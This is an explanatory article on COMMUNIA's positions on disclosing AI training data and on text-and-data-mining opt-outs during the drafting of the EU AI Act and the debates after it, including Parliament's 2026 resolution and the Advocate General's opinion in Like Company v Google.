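# COMMUNIA and the copyright rules of the EU AI Act

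## COMMUNIA and the copyright rules under negotiation in 2023

COMMUNIA is a European association that campaigns for the public domain, the works and knowledge that anyone may use without a copyright holder's permission. In 2023 it joined a dispute over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Companies had trained systems such as ChatGPT on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it copied from the internet and under copyright, and some kept their training data secret. EU lawmakers wanted developers to disclose information about this material. COMMUNIA supported disclosure but opposed requiring developers to list every work they had used.

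COMMUNIA began as a research network funded by the European Commission from 2007 to 2011. According to Creative Commons' *COMMUNIA explores role of digital public domain in final report* (2012), it gathered more than 50 members, who then decided to continue as a nonprofit. The association does not want to abolish copyright, but in a policy paper, COMMUNIA (2015) called for shorter terms of protection and wider exceptions, which let people use a work without permission. One of its demands, directly relevant to AI, was that researchers should be free to analyse by computer whatever they can already read. Its slogan for this was "the right to read is the right to mine". COMMUNIA therefore already supported legal mining when it entered the AI debate. Teresa Nobre, an attorney and its legal director, spoke for it on AI. According to COMMUNIA's profile *Teresa Nobre*, she coordinated its work on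 how EU countries put the 2019 Copyright Directive, the starting point for nearly everyone in the dispute, into national law.

### What the Copyright Directive allows

The EU's Copyright Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), defines text and data mining (TDM) as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Copyright does not forbid looking for patterns, but a computer usually has to copy a work to analyse it, and copying needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. The directive requires every EU country to provide two exceptions for TDM.

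Article 3 lets research organisations (such as universities and research hospitals) and cultural heritage institutions (such as libraries and museums) copy works to mine them for scientific research. They may bring in private partners, but a body doesn't count as a research organisation if a company controls it and gets preferential access to its results. They may keep the copies, with suitable security, so that others can verify the research later. Rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, and Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts it unenforceable.

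Anyone can use Article 4 for any purpose, including building a commercial product, but it gives the miner a weaker position. Miners may keep copies only as long as the mining requires. A contract can exclude mining altogether, since the safeguard in Article 7 does not extend to Article 4 (Verfassungsblog, 2025). The exception also does not apply to any work whose rightsholder has "expressly reserved" its use, which is known as the opt-out.

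Both articles also require lawful access, which a subscription or an open-access licence provides. Under the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law), content freely available online also counts. A company may therefore mine an open news site under Article 4 without asking permission, unless the publisher has opted out. Breaking through a paywall would not count as lawful access.

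A rightsholder who does nothing has, in effect, allowed commercial mining. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a human-rights body separate from the EU, objected that the exceptions put the onus on copyright holders and give them no payment. It also doubts that the exceptions cover generative AI, because EU law permits exceptions only in special cases that neither interfere with a work's normal exploitation nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder's interests. Whether training counts as mining is a separate, less disputed question. In *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*, Quintais (2025) considers it mostly settled that the definition of mining covers the training of AI models, but leaves open whether it covers every act of copying during training.

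The boundary between Articles 3 and 4 matters because only Article 4 has an opt-out. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes datasets for machine learning, some of which commercial developers use. After a photographer sued LAION for copying a picture, a Hamburg court ruled in September 2024 that LAION was a research organisation and that the research exception in Article 3 covered the copying. By that reasoning, a nonprofit may gather opted-out works into a dataset, but a company that copies the same works for commercial training must still satisfy Article 4.

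### Opting out, and finding out whether it worked

Under the recitals, an opt-out for material on the open web must be machine-readable, though metadata and a website's terms and conditions count as machine-readable. The most familiar tool is robots.txt, a small text file that a website's owner places at a fixed address on the site to list which parts automated visitors, called crawlers, may fetch. The owner can exclude all crawlers or only particular ones. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips whatever the owner has excluded, but the file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

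Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry association, described such tools as relatively easy to implement and already widely used. That is true for website owners, but a photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site cannot control the newspaper's robots.txt. COMMUNIA had recommended a protocol of this kind when EU countries were writing the directive into national law, but by mid-2023 it conceded that a simple choice between "mine" and "don't mine" had significant limitations for AI training data.

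There was no agreed alternative either. Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, writing in late 2023 in Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI and copyright*, found that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each extended robots.txt in their own way, so an opt-out from one company's models did not apply to any other's. Google told the US Copyright Office that its version complied with Article 4. Keller thought this was almost certainly wrong. Article 4 lets rightsholders reserve the right to mine their works without naming each company. An opt-out they must repeat for every company that trains a model, in whatever form each company prefers, is much less useful.

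A rightsholder who has correctly opted out of AI training has at least somewhere to check whether it worked if the dataset is public. João Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, gave an example in a May 2023 Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*. The company Spawning ran a website, HaveIBeenTrained, where artists could withdraw their work from the training data for the next version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. By Spawning's own count, more than a billion artworks had been withdrawn by late April.

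When training data is secret, rightsholders can't search it for their works. A model's output is poor evidence of what it was trained on, because models rarely reproduce a training work closely. Quintais noted that even the artists suing the maker of Stable Diffusion accepted in their complaint that its images were unlikely to closely match any specific training image. Server logs may record a crawler's visit, but not whether its copies ended up in a model, and a developer may have got the same work from another site. Rightsholders therefore have a legal right to refuse the use of their works but no practical way to learn of a breach. For this reason, the argument about opt-outs became one about disclosure, and it moved to the AI Act, the one relevant law still open for amendment.

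### The AI Act up to Parliament's vote

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal resembled product-safety law in that it banned some uses of AI and set conditions on others that it classed as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. It contained nothing on copyright. The Council, where the national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, and that position contained nothing on copyright either.

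Parliament was the last of the three institutions to settle its position. A draft that leaked in spring 2023 included a duty to publish a summary of the copyrighted training data. The text that two committees adopted on 11 May required this summary to be "sufficiently detailed". The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

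The duty was in a new Article 28b on "foundation models", then the term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In the official text on EUR-Lex, paragraph 4(c) required providers of foundation models used for generative AI to document and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law".

Slaughter and May's *Transparency and generative AI*, a law firm's commentary on the committee text, saw problems whether "sufficient" detail meant a lot or a little. Developers could hardly comply with a demand for granular disclosure, given the millions of items involved, while a very general summary might tell rightsholders nothing they could use. The firm also noted a third reading, on which developers would summarise how they had used protected data rather than the data itself, though Parliament's press announcement suggested otherwise.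 *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act*, by Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the free licences of that name, proposed a middle course in which developers could name the datasets they had used, such as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and rightsholders could then check those for their own works. That does not help in the hard case, where the dataset is not public.

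The other difficulty was the phrase "protected under copyright law", because developers often cannot tell what is protected. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no complete register. The threshold of originality is low enough that an ordinary blog post or holiday photograph may well pass it. Protection and ownership vary from country to country, and the ownership information attached to works is poor. A developer could perhaps hire lawyers to check a few hundred documents, but not hundreds of billions of words.

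Quintais, who set out most of these obstacles in the May blog post, concluded that providers could not comply if Parliament wanted an itemised list identifying the owners. Parliament had added the duty late and without assessing its impact, and Quintais suggested changing it to a duty to make best efforts to document how a provider deals with copyrighted data. The criticism of the wording seems fair, but the reason for the duty still held, since compliance with the opt-out still could not be checked.

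### The Spanish presidency's proposals

The Act then went into trilogues, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a law's text. They began on the evening of Parliament's vote and continued on 18 July and on 2 and 3 October. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council for the second half of the year, so its officials negotiated with Parliament and drafted the compromises.

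Their first ideas on copyright are in a restricted paper of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which prepared national delegations for the trilogue of 24 October. The officials started from the opt-out, which they took to cover AI training, and argued that enforcing it needed "targeted provisions". They proposed that providers of foundation models should:

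- demonstrate that they had taken adequate measures to train their models in compliance with EU copyright law, and in particular to respect opt-outs;
- publish information about their policies on copyright;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary "about the content used for training", following a template from a new supervisory body, the future AI Office.

The change in the summary looks small, but it removes one of the two difficulties in Parliament's text. If the summary covers all training content, a developer no longer has to sort protected works from unprotected ones. The phrase "sufficiently detailed" survived, but someone would now have to define it. Asking for copyright policies was also a different approach from describing data, because a rightsholder who knows which opt-out signals a company obeys can at least use one of those. COMMUNIA called the proposals an important step in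 the right direction but objected that the summary remained vague.

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the meeting of 24 October seemed to bring the two sides close to a tiered scheme with stricter duties for the most powerful models, and the presidency presented draft text for it on 5 November. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that France, Germany and Italy then objected to having rules for foundation models in the Act itself. Their objections concerned innovation and safety far more than copyright, but the copyright duties were part of the same package and could have been dropped with it, as Keller warned at the time.

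The presidency tried again with a second Council of the European Union paper, dated 28 November. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and reduced the copyright rules to two short duties. Providers would have to adopt a policy to respect EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs, with state-of-the-art technology where applicable. They would also have to publish the summary of training content using the AI Office's template. Codes of practice could help determine how detailed the summary should be.

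The October proposal required providers to demonstrate their compliance and tell the public about their copyright policies. The November article required them to have a policy but not to publish it. The paper's covering note still described the policies as something providers would publish, so the officials may have dropped that requirement by accident. The final Act kept the November wording of both duties almost unchanged.

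Negotiators met again on 6 December and reached a political deal on the whole Act that same week.

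## What COMMUNIA asked for and why

COMMUNIA published its position on AI training in April 2023, before Parliament's committees had adopted the disclosure duty, and developed that position in posts and statements until November. Throughout, it demanded that lawmakers keep the TDM exceptions and that developers be more open about their training data. It was less consistent about how much detail developers should disclose.

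### The case for an opt-out that people can check

COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine* was the starting point. It deals only with the material that goes into a model and leaves the legal status of the output for later. COMMUNIA accepted that generative AI raised concerns about creators' livelihoods and about a few technology companies concentrating resources, but it did not think copyright law could address all of these concerns.

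In the United States, the debate over training was mostly about fair use, a general defence to copyright claims. EU law has no such defence, so a developer without permission needs a specific exception. COMMUNIA argued that the TDM exceptions fit because training relies on finding correlations in data, and the directive's definition of mining includes looking for correlations. COMMUNIA also cited the directive's history. Parliament's summary, published after the directive's adoption, gave AI development as one purpose of Article 4, and the Commission had since confirmed the link in reply to a parliamentary question.

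The argument for an opt-out was more practical. If developers needed permission first, they would have to find and ask the owner of every work. Libraries that digitise their collections already struggle to do this, because many owners never managed their rights or stopped doing so long ago. Training on the open web involves far more owners than any library project, and many of them, such as people who wrote old forum posts, aren't offering licences. COMMUNIA concluded that requiring permission would make such works unusable even if their owners had no objection, so use without permission had to remain the default. Owners who cared could opt out, either to keep their works out of training or to negotiate a licence, alone or through a collective body.

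This argument works well for forum posts but less well for working artists. Copyright normally protects a work without any action from its owner, and an owner who says nothing has not given permission. COMMUNIA showed that reversing this rule makes far more material available, but not that silent owners have agreed. Some are silent because they don't care, and others because they have never heard of the opt-out.

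To address part of this problem, COMMUNIA's paper recommended that providers of generative models "publicly disclose the use of all materials used as training data", copyrighted or not. Without disclosure, creators would have to trust developers to respect their opt-outs. Creators should be able to learn which of their works a developer had used and how. They could then decide whether to opt out and would be better placed to negotiate. Anyone should be able to verify that developers had followed the law. The paper also said that disclosure should be "reasonable and proportionate" and should not create an undue burden, a qualification that became important later.

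### Why not list every work?

COMMUNIA returned to the subject in mid-2023, when the trilogues had just begun and there was a text to respond to. It welcomed Parliament's disclosure duty but argued that developers could not name the author, the owner or even the title of each protected work. For the vast majority of works, this information does not exist in usable form. Rightsholders would have to publish it and attach it to their works before developers could pass it on. COMMUNIA also wanted the duty to cover all training data, because developers could not be expected to know which items were under copyright.

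The missing information is a strong objection to a list of authors and titles, but not to every list. A crawler needs the address of each page it fetches, so a developer could record and publish the addresses without identifying any authors. COMMUNIA later objected, in November, to the quantity of data, which it called "unfathomable". This is a real drawback, although nobody would have to read the whole list. Spawning's opt-out website suggests that software can handle very large numbers of individual works, at least when the dataset is public.

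COMMUNIA wanted developers to disclose something about their data even when they didn't know the details. In the mid-2023 post, it thought that those who used public datasets could probably comply by naming the dataset, even if the dataset lacked details about each work. It was mainly concerned about companies such as OpenAI that disclosed nothing. It wanted lawmakers to force them to publish some documentation and, at a minimum, to show that they had not used opted-out works.

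COMMUNIA suggested a data trust for developers willing to let others inspect their data. A data trust is a body that holds data on behalf of others and controls who can use it. Developers would deposit their training data with the trust, which would keep it accessible for checking compliance with the law. In principle, a photographer could then find out whether a dataset contained a particular picture without the developer having to publish the dataset. This is an attractive way to reconcile secrecy with checking, but COMMUNIA gave it only one sentence and did not specify who would run the trust, who could search it or who would pay. Participation would have been voluntary.

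### Standards for opting out

Transparency about opt-outs is of limited use if developers and rightsholders disagree about what counts as one. In April COMMUNIA asked the Commission to help define technical standards, and in mid-2023 it proposed that the Commission bring together developers, rightsholders, civil society and academics to agree on them.

*Defining best practices for opting out of ML training* (Keller and Warso, 2023), published on 29 September, examined how the opt-out could work technically. COMMUNIA took up the brief the same day in a post with the same title and the added words "time to act". The brief's central requirement was a common vocabulary, so that a rightsholder's refusal means the same thing whether it appears in robots.txt, in an image file or in a website's terms of use. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* returned to this requirement after a Hamburg appeal court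 had ruled in the LAION case. The court held that software must be able to act on an opt-out automatically, but it gave little guidance on how to make that work at scale, and the standards COMMUNIA wanted in 2023 were still missing.

A week later, COMMUNIA (2023) reported on a podcast in which Nobre called for more openness across the whole copyright system, from rightsholders as well as developers. COMMUNIA had long wanted a database of copyrighted works, which could also help to manage opt-outs. The April paper had gone further and linked its AI recommendations to an older COMMUNIA demand that only works registered by their authors should get full copyright protection. A register would supply much of the missing information about authors and titles, but it would also be a much bigger reform than anything under discussion in the AI Act, so it did not help the negotiators that autumn.

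### The October statement and lighter duties for small developers

On 23 October, the day before a trilogue meeting, COMMUNIA issued a joint statement with Creative Commons and Wikimedia Europe, the European association of the movement behind Wikipedia. COMMUNIA's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) lists three signatories, but other copies describe the backers differently. Creative Commons' *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) refers to unnamed "additional organizations", and the introduction to Centrum Cyfrowe's *Statement on Transparency in the AI Act* (2023) mentions only Creative Commons and COMMUNIA.

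The signatories welcomed the Spanish presidency's idea that developers should disclose their copyright policies. They were firmer than COMMUNIA had been before about the limits of disclosure. They said developers should not have to "literally list out every item in the training content", because this was impractical and was not needed to implement opt-outs or check compliance with Article 4.

They also asked for lighter duties on small and medium-sized companies, non-commercial developers and models built with free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify. A large company can pay a compliance department to document its data, whereas a university group or a start-up may have to give up. The signatories feared that heavy duties would leave AI development to a few wealthy companies, a concentration COMMUNIA had worried about in April. Lighter duties also make sense for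 academic researchers because rightsholders cannot opt out of Article 3, so there are no opt-outs to check.

The case for open-source developers is less clear. Publishing a model's code does not reveal its training data, and rightsholders have the same interest in knowing whether an open model used opted-out works. Small developers may deserve simpler paperwork, but opt-outs still bind them. The statement's request for "less onerous burdens" could be met by simplifying disclosure without abolishing it.

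### The November proposal: sources and protocols

COMMUNIA rejected both a vague summary and a complete list, and on 7 November it proposed an alternative. It wanted the Act to drop the "sufficiently detailed summary" and require a detailed account of how the developer had complied with copyright law while collecting data and training the model. This account would include lists of the websites and other sources the developer had taken data from and the machine-readable opt-out protocols it had obeyed.

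COMMUNIA wanted the new body created by the Act, either Parliament's AI Office or the Council's AI Board, to settle the level of detail and develop best practices. It insisted that this body be independent and accountable. It also warned negotiators against using ambiguous wording to get a deal before the European elections, since the uncertainty would remain after them.

For example, a news publisher might exclude AI crawlers in its robots.txt file. If a developer lists the publisher's site as a source and also claims to obey robots.txt, the publisher has found a contradiction and can demand an explanation. If the developer lists the site but recognises only some other protocol, the publisher learns that its opt-out probably went unread. The publisher doesn't need a list of articles in either case. A list of sources would also reveal the use of a pirate library, which would help to check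 whether the developer had lawful access. The best argument for COMMUNIA's position is that the legal questions are where a developer got its copies and whether it obeyed the owner's instructions, and one can often answer both without knowing the name of any work.

A list of sources is much less useful to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's websites. It might show that the developer copied from a newspaper, but not whether the developer copied a particular photograph. The same problem arises when an opt-out is attached to the picture itself. The date of copying matters too, because a site that blocked crawlers in June may have allowed them in May. COMMUNIA claimed that itemised disclosure would bring "no additional benefits" for checking opt-outs and lawful access, which is roughly right for a publisher that controls its own site but wrong for many individual creators.

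### Did COMMUNIA change its mind?

In April COMMUNIA wanted disclosure of "all materials", but by October it opposed a list of every item. The phrase "reasonable and proportionate" partly reconciles these positions. "All" can refer to the range of data, protected and unprotected, rather than to the detail required about each piece. COMMUNIA had explained the April recommendation this way in mid-2023, months before the joint statement, so it did not invent this reading in October. The April paper also did not explicitly ask for a list of works.

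The April paper said creators should know "which of their works have been used for training and how". A list of sources would let a creator with her own website make a decent guess, but it would not help a photographer or session musician whose work is scattered across the web. By November, COMMUNIA described the purpose of transparency more narrowly, as letting creators assess whether developers had used lawful sources and respected opt-outs. That aim is more achievable, but it gives less help to a creator who has not opted out and wants to know whether her work is valuable enough to developers to be worth licensing.

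The November proposal did not include the data trust, which could have closed much of this gap by allowing searches for individual works without a public list.

### Do the exceptions cover AI training?

COMMUNIA's objection to a work-by-work list depends on its view that Article 4 covers commercial training. If it does, developers need lawful access and must respect opt-outs, so disclosure can focus on those two conditions. If it does not, developers needed permission for every protected work they copied in the EU, unless another exception applied, and rightsholders would have an obvious reason to ask which works those were.

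The wording of the directive favours COMMUNIA, because its definition of mining is broad and mentions no particular technology. The history is less conclusive, because although lawmakers in 2019 evidently expected Article 4 to help AI, they may have been thinking only of software that sorts documents or detects fraud, and not of models that write and draw. COMMUNIA itself wrote in mid-2023 that some of these systems produced stock images and background music so cheaply and well that they posed an "existential risk" to certain groups of creators. This is awkward for its legal argument, because it supports PACE's doubt that generative AI meets the three-step test, the EU's conditions for copyright exceptions.

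COMMUNIA also assumed in April that a trained model stores no copies of the works. That is too strong, since models occasionally reproduce a training work closely. Article 4 lets miners keep copies only for as long as the mining requires, so even if it covers copying during training, it might not cover a copy that remains in the finished model.

In 2025 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, drafted a report on copyright and generative AI that did not accept that the exceptions applied to AI training. The version that Parliament adopted in early 2026 does accept this, and COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* describes the change as the most important improvement on the draft. COMMUNIA was still unhappy with a passage that calls for press and news publishers to have "full control" over AI uses of their content, including a requirement for explicit consent.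 It feared that this could take news out of the exceptions altogether. The report is a political statement and does not oblige the Commission to propose a law.

### Like Company v Google

The courts may settle the matter, though perhaps not soon. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini. It alleged that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's language models and had reproduced them in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Verfassungsblog (2025) traces the dispute to a summary of an article about relocating dolphins. A Budapest court referred four questions, two of them about training, to the EU's Court of Justice (case C-250/25).

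In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to propose a solution to the judges, advised the Court not to answer the training questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar found no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, and the special right of press publishers covers only online uses. The questions were therefore hypothetical.

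Szpunar answered them anyway, for completeness, and largely agreed with COMMUNIA. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) concluded that, as a rule, the TDM exception permits the use of protected works to train large language models. Szpunar reasoned that training involves copying in the legal sense, so developers need an exception, and that the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 provide one. Szpunar also found that the three-step test does not require a different reading, which directly answers PACE's objection. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, goes further, arguing that training as such is not copying because it encodes statistical patterns rather than protected expression, but relies on Article 4 in case the Court disagrees.

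*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists lawful access as one of the limits on the permission. This rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries (large unauthorised collections of books and papers). A developer's list of sources would be a natural place to look for such sources.

Szpunar was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers, which COMMUNIA's April paper had not covered. A chatbot that fetches a news article and uses it to write an answer may infringe the publisher's right. That depends on whether it obtained the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, and on whether the answer only relates the facts or recognisably reuses the article's expression so much that the reader no longer needs the original.

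The opinion gives COMMUNIA's legal premise good but incomplete support. It does not bind the Court, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. The judges had only begun to deliberate when it was published and had not ruled as of November 2026. If they follow Szpunar's advice, they will decide the case without ruling on training, leaving that question open. The European Copyright Society had also urged the Court to be cautious, partly because the facts of the case were so unclear.

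COMMUNIA also expected the opt-out to help rightsholders negotiate licences. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. Schrepel objects most to the assumption that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found to be true. If Schrepel's doubt is justified, even a perfectly transparent opt-out might let a publisher refuse use of its work without getting it a licensing deal.

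## The opposing demands: a list of every work, or less public detail

COMMUNIA wanted enough disclosure for people to check whether opt-outs were respected. Creators' organisations wanted more, partly because they had never accepted the opt-out rule as fair. Many developers wanted to reveal less, and in January 2024 the French government backed their position.

### What creators' organisations wanted

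On 23 November 2023, two weeks before the final negotiations, thirteen federations of writers, translators, journalists, composers, actors and other creative workers published a joint appeal, the European Writers' Council's *For an innovation and creator friendly AI Act* (2023). They complained that AI companies were using their members' works, voices and images without knowledge, consent or payment. They wanted strong record-keeping duties and a requirement for the companies to prove that training had complied with the law. Without transparency, they argued, neither the Copyright Directive nor EU data protection law had "the slightest chance to work".

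The signatories asked for the highest level of transparency, though not literally for a list of every work. An earlier statement by thirteen federations, CEATL's *AI Act* (2023), had called for "absolute transparency" so that creators could agree to uses of their work and receive fair pay. Only a list seems likely to achieve that, because a translator who wants payment for her translations has to know which of them a developer used.

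The November signatories also asked lawmakers not to mention Article 4 in the Act, arguing that the opt-out's "legitimacy and effectiveness" were still unproven. This accounts for much of their disagreement with COMMUNIA, which treated the opt-out as the rule and designed its disclosure proposals around it.

Companies in the creative industries made a more commercial argument. Creativity Works! (2025), a coalition that includes book publishers, film producers, broadcasters and football leagues, said in *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns* that rightsholders could neither enforce their rights nor negotiate fair licences without comprehensive information about training data. A publisher can hardly price past use without knowing how much of its catalogue a developer copied. An organisation that collects money for thousands of artists also needs to know whose works were used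 so that it can pay the right people.

France's Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property (CSPLA) advises the culture ministry. CSPLA (2024) reports evidence that when a rightsholder asks a developer directly about the use of their works, the developer asks for the names of the works and the sources from which it supposedly took them. The rightsholder usually can't know the sources, so the council called this an "insurmountable burden of proof". The culture committee of the French Sénat made a similar point in 2026, saying that only the AI companies know whether, when and how they used a work.

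This is a good reason to make the party that copies keep the records. A developer can easily log what its crawler fetches, but an outsider cannot reconstruct the log afterwards. Buick (2025), in *Copyright and AI training data*, cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that many AI companies kept no internal records of their training data, for fear that the records would be used as evidence against them. Not keeping records helps these companies as long as rightsholders have to prove copying.

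The council wanted developers to publish the web addresses they had harvested, with dates, for any material that was not in the public domain or under a free licence. It accepted that they could not supply titles and owners' names they did not have, so this version of the list avoids COMMUNIA's objection that the information does not exist. The council also rejected the objection about quantity, on the grounds that companies that build models with billions of parameters can list billions of addresses. A billion addresses of 100 characters each take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

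### Parliament asks for an itemised list

The European Parliament went further than the council in its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted on 10 March by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions. Parliament wanted "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". It also wanted similar openness about uses after training, such as when a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question. For these uses, companies would have to identify their crawlers to the websites they visit and keep detailed records of their crawling.

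As under Parliament's 2023 text, a developer would have to work out which items copyright protects. Publishing a plain list of web addresses does not require this.

Parliament also wanted a rebuttable presumption of use. Normally a rightsholder who sues must prove that the developer copied the work. Under the presumption, if the developer had not met its transparency duties, the court would assume that the developer had used the work unless the developer could show otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. Parliament also suggested that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), notify rightsholders when a developer used their content and check whether developers had disclosed enough.

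None of this binds the European Commission (2026), which sent its reply in July. The itemised list appears only in the resolution's recitals. In the numbered paragraphs, which contain the requests, Parliament asks for "transparency and source documentation" and wants the Commission to take account of trade secrets. It does not specify whether the list should be public or go only to the intermediary. The large majority is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that Parliament supports a public list of every work.

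COMMUNIA had replied in January, before the committee vote, in *INI on copyright and generative AI* (an INI is a report that Parliament writes on its own initiative). It called the list "unimplementable", repeating its 2023 objection about the scale of the data. It also opposed detailed records of what a model fetches while answering users, because it saw no clear public benefit in them and feared they would harm privacy. The privacy objection is serious, since a log of the pages a chatbot fetched could reveal a lot about what its users asked.

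COMMUNIA was more open to the presumption. Axel Voss's original draft had made it irrebuttable, so a developer could not overturn it even by proving that it had never used the work. COMMUNIA considered the rebuttable version "a more reasonable demand". It still recommended that the committee reject the report. After the committee adopted the report, COMMUNIA counted the limits on the presumption among the "clear improvements". It also welcomed stronger safeguards for users' rights and the removal of a demand for immediate compulsory compensation.

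Accepting the presumption but not the list is difficult because Parliament's resolution ties the presumption to the transparency duties it sets out. If those duties include a list that nobody can compile, every developer fails to meet them and the presumption applies to all. COMMUNIA's position therefore works only if something else triggers the presumption. Nobre and Nielbock had already suggested this on COMMUNIA's behalf in July 2025. They wanted developers to make public commitments on how they comply with opt-outs, and thought a presumption could rest on "a different set of indicators". One such indicator might be server logs that record a developer's crawler fetching pages from a site that excluded it.

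With a trigger like that, the presumption could give rightsholders some of what they want from a list. A developer that expects to have to prove it did not use a work has good reason to keep records, even if it never publishes them. Proving non-use would be hardest for small developers with poor records, the ones COMMUNIA wanted to protect.

### An illustrator and three kinds of disclosure

Suppose an illustrator uses robots.txt to exclude AI crawlers from her website. A magazine she once worked for still shows one of her pictures on its site, which has no opt-out. The same picture is in a public image dataset. A developer trains an image generator on that dataset and on pages it crawled itself. The table compares what she could learn about each copy.

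| Copy of the picture | Work-by-work list with addresses and dates | List of domains | List of protocols obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her own site | Whether the developer took it from there, and when | Whether the developer took anything from the site | Whether the developer claims to obey robots.txt |
| On the magazine's site | Whether the developer took it from there, and when | Whether the developer took anything from the magazine | Nothing about this copy |
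| In the public dataset | Whether the developer used it | Nothing, unless the developer also names the dataset | Nothing about this copy |

For her own site, the two shorter lists are nearly enough, as they are for a news publisher, though she also needs to know when the developer copied the site. She would still have to trust the developer, because a list of protocols is its own account of its behaviour. COMMUNIA therefore went too far in November 2023 when it wrote that information about developers' copyright policies would let creators "be certain" that their opt-outs were respected.

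If the developer names the dataset, a copyright holder can search it for her picture herself. She might still not know whether the developer filtered the picture out before training.

The magazine's copy is the hard case. Only the work-by-work list can settle it, and only if the list is in a form she can use. The magazine may have saved the picture under a number and without her name, and Buick notes that titles and authors are often wrong or missing in material scraped from the web. A web address would work better, if she knows the magazine still has the picture. To find copies she doesn't know about, she would need a tool that compares images.

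This case may disprove COMMUNIA's claim that such detail is unnecessary for checking opt-outs, depending on what her opt-out covers. The directive allows rightsholders to reserve the use of their works, which suggests that her refusal applies to the picture wherever it appears. In that case, the developer has breached the opt-out, and she cannot discover that without information about individual works. The developer can answer that its crawler found no machine-readable refusal on the magazine's site. If the opt-out applies only where she placed it, the developer has respected it and COMMUNIA is largely right.

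COMMUNIA's plans for the opt-out support the second reading. Nobre and Nielbock welcomed the idea of a central register of opt-outs, which would be most useful if creators could opt out once for each work and have that apply everywhere. To check that a developer had respected the register, someone would have to compare the registered works with the training data.

The comparison need not be public. Buick sees private records as an obvious solution but thinks Article 4's time limit on keeping copies complicates it. That problem seems manageable, because a developer could delete the pictures and keep a log of addresses, dates and digital fingerprints (short codes computed from each file that can later identify identical copies).

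### Trade secrets

Developers had commercial reasons to oppose a public list. In *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*, Martin Coulter of Reuters quotes Matthieu Riouf, the head of the image-editing company Photoroom, who said that seeing his competitors' datasets would be "a dream come true", and that they would feel the same about his. Riouf also compared training data to the part of a recipe that the best chefs keep secret. A developer that has spent months finding good data does lose an advantage if a rival can quickly copy its list of sources.

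In 2023, OpenAI gave a similar reason for disclosing almost nothing about the data used to train GPT-4, though it had named the main sources for GPT-3. It also said that secrecy was safer. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, argued that details of the data would help careless or malicious people build powerful models. Buick finds this safety argument unconvincing because it could justify any measure that keeps competitors out, and suggests that a model's weights, the numbers set during training, are more sensitive than a description of its data. Many observers suspect that the main motive for secrecy is fear of copyright claims.

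Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, supported greater transparency but told Reuters that others in the industry did not share his view. Dragos Tudorache, one of the lawmakers who oversaw the Act in Parliament, wanted disclosure detailed enough for Scarlett Johansson or Beyoncé to know whether a developer had used their work.

France raised the issue in January 2024, after the political deal but before national governments had approved the text. COMMUNIA's *AI Act* recounts a report in *Le Monde* that the French government thought a public summary of training data would violate the business secrets of developers such as the French start-up Mistral. France proposed that a third party should instead collect rightsholders' requests and put them to the companies. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had been lobbying their governments over the Act, according to Insurance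 Journal (2024).

France did not get the third party it wanted, and the summary remained public. It dropped its opposition before the vote on 2 February, after securing a mention of business secrecy in a recital, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

### Is a list of ingredients a recipe?

COMMUNIA had argued against the French proposal in the week of the vote. Its first point was that the compromise text already called for a summary that was broad in scope rather than technically detailed. A developer could write one by naming its main datasets and describing its other sources. COMMUNIA said this would no more reveal a developer's recipe than the list of ingredients on a bottle of Coca-Cola reveals how to make the drink.

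The comparison is only partly helpful. Unlike a food label, which lists sugar but not the company that supplied it, a list of websites identifies the suppliers, and a developer may want to hide an unusual choice of suppliers. The comparison also doesn't settle how much detail to publish. The French council also distinguished ingredients from recipes in its December 2024 report, but it counted individual web addresses as ingredients, while COMMUNIA counted whole datasets.

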